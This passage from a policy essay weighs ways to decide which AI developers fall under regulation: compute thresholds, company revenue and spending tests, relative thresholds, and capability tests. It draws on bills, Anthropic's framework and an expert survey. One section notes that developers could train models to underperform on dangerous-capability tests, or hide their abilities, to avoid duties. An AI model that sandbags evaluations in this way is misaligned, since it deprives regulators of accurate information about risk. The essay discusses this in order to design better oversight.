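| Every model | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The combined rule catches two more dangerous models than the 10^26 threshold but leads to three more needless reviews, so it is better if missing a dangerous model is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless review. The 10^25 threshold alone catches one more dangerous model than the combined rule but leads to another 34 needless reviews. It is the best rule in the table only if a miss is between 34 and 39 times as bad as a needless review. If a miss is worse than that, the regulator should review every model.

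This result assumes that a developer's size helps predict danger in a way that compute doesn't. The size test removes 34 of the 51 harmless models but only 1 of the 9 dangerous ones. If size had nothing to do with danger, keeping 25 of the 60 models would keep about 4 of the dangerous ones, fewer than the 10^26 threshold catches by flagging 20 models. The assumption is plausible for abilities that appear first in the best models, because large developers can afford more research, which may get them more capability from each FLOP. It is much less plausible for fraud, where small models already seem good enough.

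M is also smaller than the damage from a catastrophe, because most of the dangerous models will never cause one and a review won't always prevent the damage. Suppose a missed model has a 1 percent chance of doing a billion dollars of damage, and a review would have prevented it half the time. M is then $5 million. The lower threshold is better than the higher one if a review costs $200,000, since M equals the cost of 25 reviews, but not if a review costs $2 million, since M then equals the cost of only 2.5.

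A threshold accurate enough for one duty may therefore be far too inaccurate for another. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous models, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could lose its lead through a needless delay of that length, whereas a needless notification would only mean some paperwork. This is a good reason to follow Heim and Koessler's rule that a crude trigger should bring only light duties.

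*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast developers increase capabilities or the resources that go into them. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A needless flag would burden a developer most under the first two, so they need more accurate triggers. The original version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with needless flags by company size, applying its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending (Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*).

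### Compute, but never alone

A third position, between those of the critics and the defenders, is that the law should use compute but never rely on it alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reaches roughly this conclusion. California's governor requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report says that training compute "should not be used alone" and that, if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter.

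The best argument for this position is that the available measures have different weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues compare possible triggers by when their values become known, how easily they can be measured, and whether outsiders can check them. A developer knows its training compute first, its test results later and its number of users last. A rule about how to choose training data would be useless if the developer learned only after release that it applied. A law can therefore use compute to tell developers that they must prepare, test results to decide what safeguards they need, and numbers of users to find the models that many businesses depend on.

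European law already allows some of this. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP based on other criteria, including its benchmark results, the size of its training data, the energy used in training, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical thresholds don't cover. Bommasani and colleagues think regulators need the power to replace a measure as well as change its threshold.

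Whether a law joins its tests with "or" or "and" matters as much as which tests it uses. Europe uses "or", so a model can qualify by its compute or by designation. Joining tests this way catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, while "and" catches fewer of both. The combined rule in the invented example missed fewer dangerous models than the 10^26 threshold only because its compute threshold was lower. Adding the size test to the 10^26 threshold could only have increased the number of misses.

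In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes an "and" rule for federal law. A developer would have to meet two conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The "or" in the second condition extends it to companies that spend heavily on AI but give their models away or earn their money from something else. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case adding a capability threshold might make sense. If McCandlish is right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the lower compute threshold would cover those that took more than 10^25.

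The framework would partly close the gap left by distillation. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to the public, including student models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The gap would remain where a small company trained the student on another company's teacher model.

Anthropic has since drafted a bill that it says represents the framework's proposals. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of doing a billion dollars of damage. Companies would have to test and report based on compute and company size, but the government would need evidence about a particular model to block it. Truthout considers the conditions for blocking a model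 too narrow. Changing the compute threshold would change which companies have to report, but it would not address that complaint.

### Whether the size test protects small developers

David Sacks objected to the 10^25 figure on the day Amodei's essay appeared. According to EconoTimes, he said it could burden smaller firms and independent developers with costs that richer companies could absorb more easily. EconoTimes does not mention the size test in its report of his remarks, so it is unclear whether he had considered it.

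The objection would be a good one against a 10^25 FLOP threshold with no size test. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run that size at about $7 million in 2024, and at the rate of decline they cite, it would now be nearer $3 million. Many startups could afford that, so the cost of training would not exempt them, contrary to the common argument made in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET.

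The size test restores the exemption. A startup that spent $50 million on research and had $20 million in revenue could train a model with 10^25 FLOP, or even 10^26, without having any duties under the framework. Small developers might still worry that a later regulator would lower the figures. Mowshowitz reports that an early critic of the FRONTIER Act raised the same worry about its thresholds. Anthropic recommends procedural and judicial limits on the agency's discretion but leaves the details open.

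Fixed compliance costs would still weigh more heavily on the smaller companies that qualify. A cost of $10 million a year, for example, would be 2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.05 percent for one that earns $20 billion. Legislators could reduce this disparity by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

Sacks's other complaint is harder to answer. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes a September post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they needed outside evaluators to "police competitors who aren’t even at the frontier". The size test does not exempt a company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI research, even if its best model is well behind. If the leading models were trained with about 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks says, a model just above Anthropic's threshold has a hundredth of their compute and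 is very unlikely to be among the best.

But Anthropic is trying to cover more than the best models. It says it based its thresholds on its understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous one. If efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, the range Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite, a developer could match one of today's 10^27 FLOP models with 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half to seven years. The threshold may therefore soon be too high for Anthropic's purpose, though it is already too low for a law about the frontier alone. Sacks and Anthropic disagree about what the law is for, and better measurements of compute won't settle that. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that bind its competitors, but that applies equally to a rule that covers only the frontier.

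### Regulating the company

Some people would drop the FLOP count and keep only the size test. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a law should apply to any developer that spent more than a set amount, such as a billion dollars, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball argued in 2024 that compute thresholds would not last.

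They accept proxies, since the law uses them constantly, but they argue that training compute is becoming a worse one and is getting harder to define. A training run may fail halfway and restart from an earlier copy of the model, and the law would have to say whether to count the repeated part twice. A model that keeps learning while people use it may never have a final compute total. A company might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model that falls below the threshold. Legislators could answer all these questions, but states might answer them differently, so the same model would be covered in one state and not in another.

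Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company could let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two of its models could be dangerous only in combination, such as a very capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Counting each model's FLOP would miss these cases, but a rule for the whole company could require precautions against them.

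Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because their products change quickly and depend on how the developer runs them. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so American law regulates drugs one at a time. But a bank's safe product can suddenly become risky if something goes wrong elsewhere in the bank, so the law regulates the bank as a whole.

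Unlike a count of FLOP per model, a spending test would include the research that lets a developer train its best model with comparatively little compute. A company would also struggle to cut research spending without falling behind competitors. It could try to avoid the test by moving the research to a subsidiary or calling it something else, so a statute would have to treat related companies as one and define AI research carefully.

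Company-based rules can miss developers that spend little. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general tests of company size, citing DeepSeek as a small company whose models became very influential. They add that a test such as the number of employees could miss leading AI developers and cover a large company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Tests of AI spending or AI revenue would exclude the large company but could still miss leading developers. Discovering a method may cost a billion dollars, but copying it costs much less. A company-based rule should therefore work best for the first developer to reach a dangerous ability and do little about those that follow.

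A spending threshold misses frugal companies and a high compute threshold misses efficient models, so a legislature could combine them with "or" and cover a developer that exceeds either one. Anthropic's rule, which uses "and", misses both groups but exempts a larger number of harmless models. California's SB 53 takes a middle course by applying some duties to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and reserving the heavier ones, including publishing a safety framework, for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

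### A threshold that follows the largest run

Heim and Koessler mention another way to repair a compute threshold, which is to keep it at a tenth of the largest current training run. The threshold then rises without new legislation. But a developer has to know the threshold to tell whether it applies, and the largest run may belong to a rival that keeps its compute secret. The regulator could solve this by collecting compute totals in confidence and publishing the threshold each January for the whole year.

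Without such reports, the threshold, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would be very uncertain. It would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the largest run took 3 × 10^26, the outside estimate for Grok 3. It would be 10^26 if Sacks's figure of 10^27 is right, and about 5 × 10^26 if the largest runs have kept growing at the rate Epoch AI projected. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered only in the first case.

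A company could game this rule by training one enormous model. That would raise the threshold for everyone, including the company's own smaller models, which might be the ones most people use. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million, so nobody would do it for this reason alone, but a company could benefit from a run it wanted anyway. Using the tenth-largest run as the reference, or an average of several, would make the threshold less sensitive to a single project.

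The more serious problem with a relative threshold is that it can stop covering models that are still dangerous. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help an amateur make a weapon, a later model with the same ability is just as dangerous, even if someone else has trained a bigger one. The rule would exempt the later model from scrutiny just as more developers became able to build it. Controlling that ability would require an additional rule.

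### A threshold set by tests

A capability trigger applies the law to any model that scores high enough on a test of a dangerous capability. The classified cyber benchmark in the federal order of June 2026 is an example. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition of this kind, based on the capabilities relevant to the risks in question and updated over time.

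Such a trigger is closer to what regulators care about. Neither DeepSeek's cheap training nor the omission of a teacher model's compute from its student's total would affect it. Its main disadvantage, which Heim and Koessler raise, is that results come too late for some precautions. A developer could test a model during training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its abilities are hardest to determine then and may still change.

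Test results can be easier for outsiders to check than compute. Anyone with access to the model can repeat a public test, as Bommasani and colleagues note, whereas checking a FLOP total may require monitoring the developer's chips. If the test is classified, only people with clearance can repeat it, and a developer that disputes its score can't examine the questions. But the questions are also much less likely to leak into training data.

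Secrecy doesn't stop a developer from training a model to do badly on purpose. A developer also has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan call these incentives "quite perverse", particularly while the public depends on the companies for much of what it knows about AI risks. Compute thresholds have less of this problem, since a company needs to know how much compute it will use in order to plan and pay for it.

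One solution is to make testing compulsory for models above a compute threshold and have someone other than the developer run the tests. The developer can then no longer avoid the duty by staying ignorant. This also keeps down the number of tests. In the invented example, suppose all 60 models above 10^25 FLOP take a short test that costs a tenth of a full review, and that 8 of the 9 dangerous models and 10 of the 51 harmless ones go on to the full review. The needless work comes to

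51 × 0.1 + 10 = 15.1 reviews,

slightly less than the 17 under the size test, with the same number of dangerous models caught. Small developers would have to take the short test, however, and the result would be worse if the test were less accurate than I have assumed here for illustration.

| Trigger | When a developer knows | How outsiders can check | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
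| Fixed FLOP threshold | Before training | From records of chip use, in principle | Distillation, or shifting work to stages that don't count |
| Fraction of the largest run | Before training, if the regulator publishes the figure | From the records of every leading developer | The same ways, and one huge run can exempt other models |
| Company revenue or research spending | Often before it plans a particular model | From audited accounts, if they separate out AI | Splitting the company or relabelling its spending |
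| Capability test | Late in training or afterwards | By repeating the test, with clearance if it is classified | Testing weakly, or training the model to hide its ability |

### What experts thought in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of experts in government, business, universities and civil society on thresholds of this kind. The survey ran between August and October 2024, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Each participant rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

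| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should use capabilities and safeguards | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
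| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Of all the statements, the experts disagreed most about whether any threshold should use training compute, though they agreed much more about what compute should not be used for. If a model exceeded a compute threshold, they favoured further risk assessment (0.97) more than notifying the government (0.65). Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 participants, in which 26 thought compute should supplement other thresholds, 3 thought it was enough by itself and 4 strongly opposed using it.

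This supports using compute with something else, but it doesn't show which combination is best. The experts preferred capability thresholds but agreed that the tests behind them weren't good enough yet. Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds were an appropriate tool, and admit that their questions may have implied that they were. The survey took place around the time OpenAI released o1, before most of the growth in reasoning training, so opinions of compute may since have fallen.

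Respondents from private companies were less supportive of using compute to choose systems for scrutiny, rating the idea −0.17 on average, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. This could be because companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, though these respondents may also know more about how training is changing. The comparison probably involves very few people, perhaps as few as 12 from companies and 33 from elsewhere. All five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report in this part of the survey are multiples of 1/12, and the others are multiples of 1/33.
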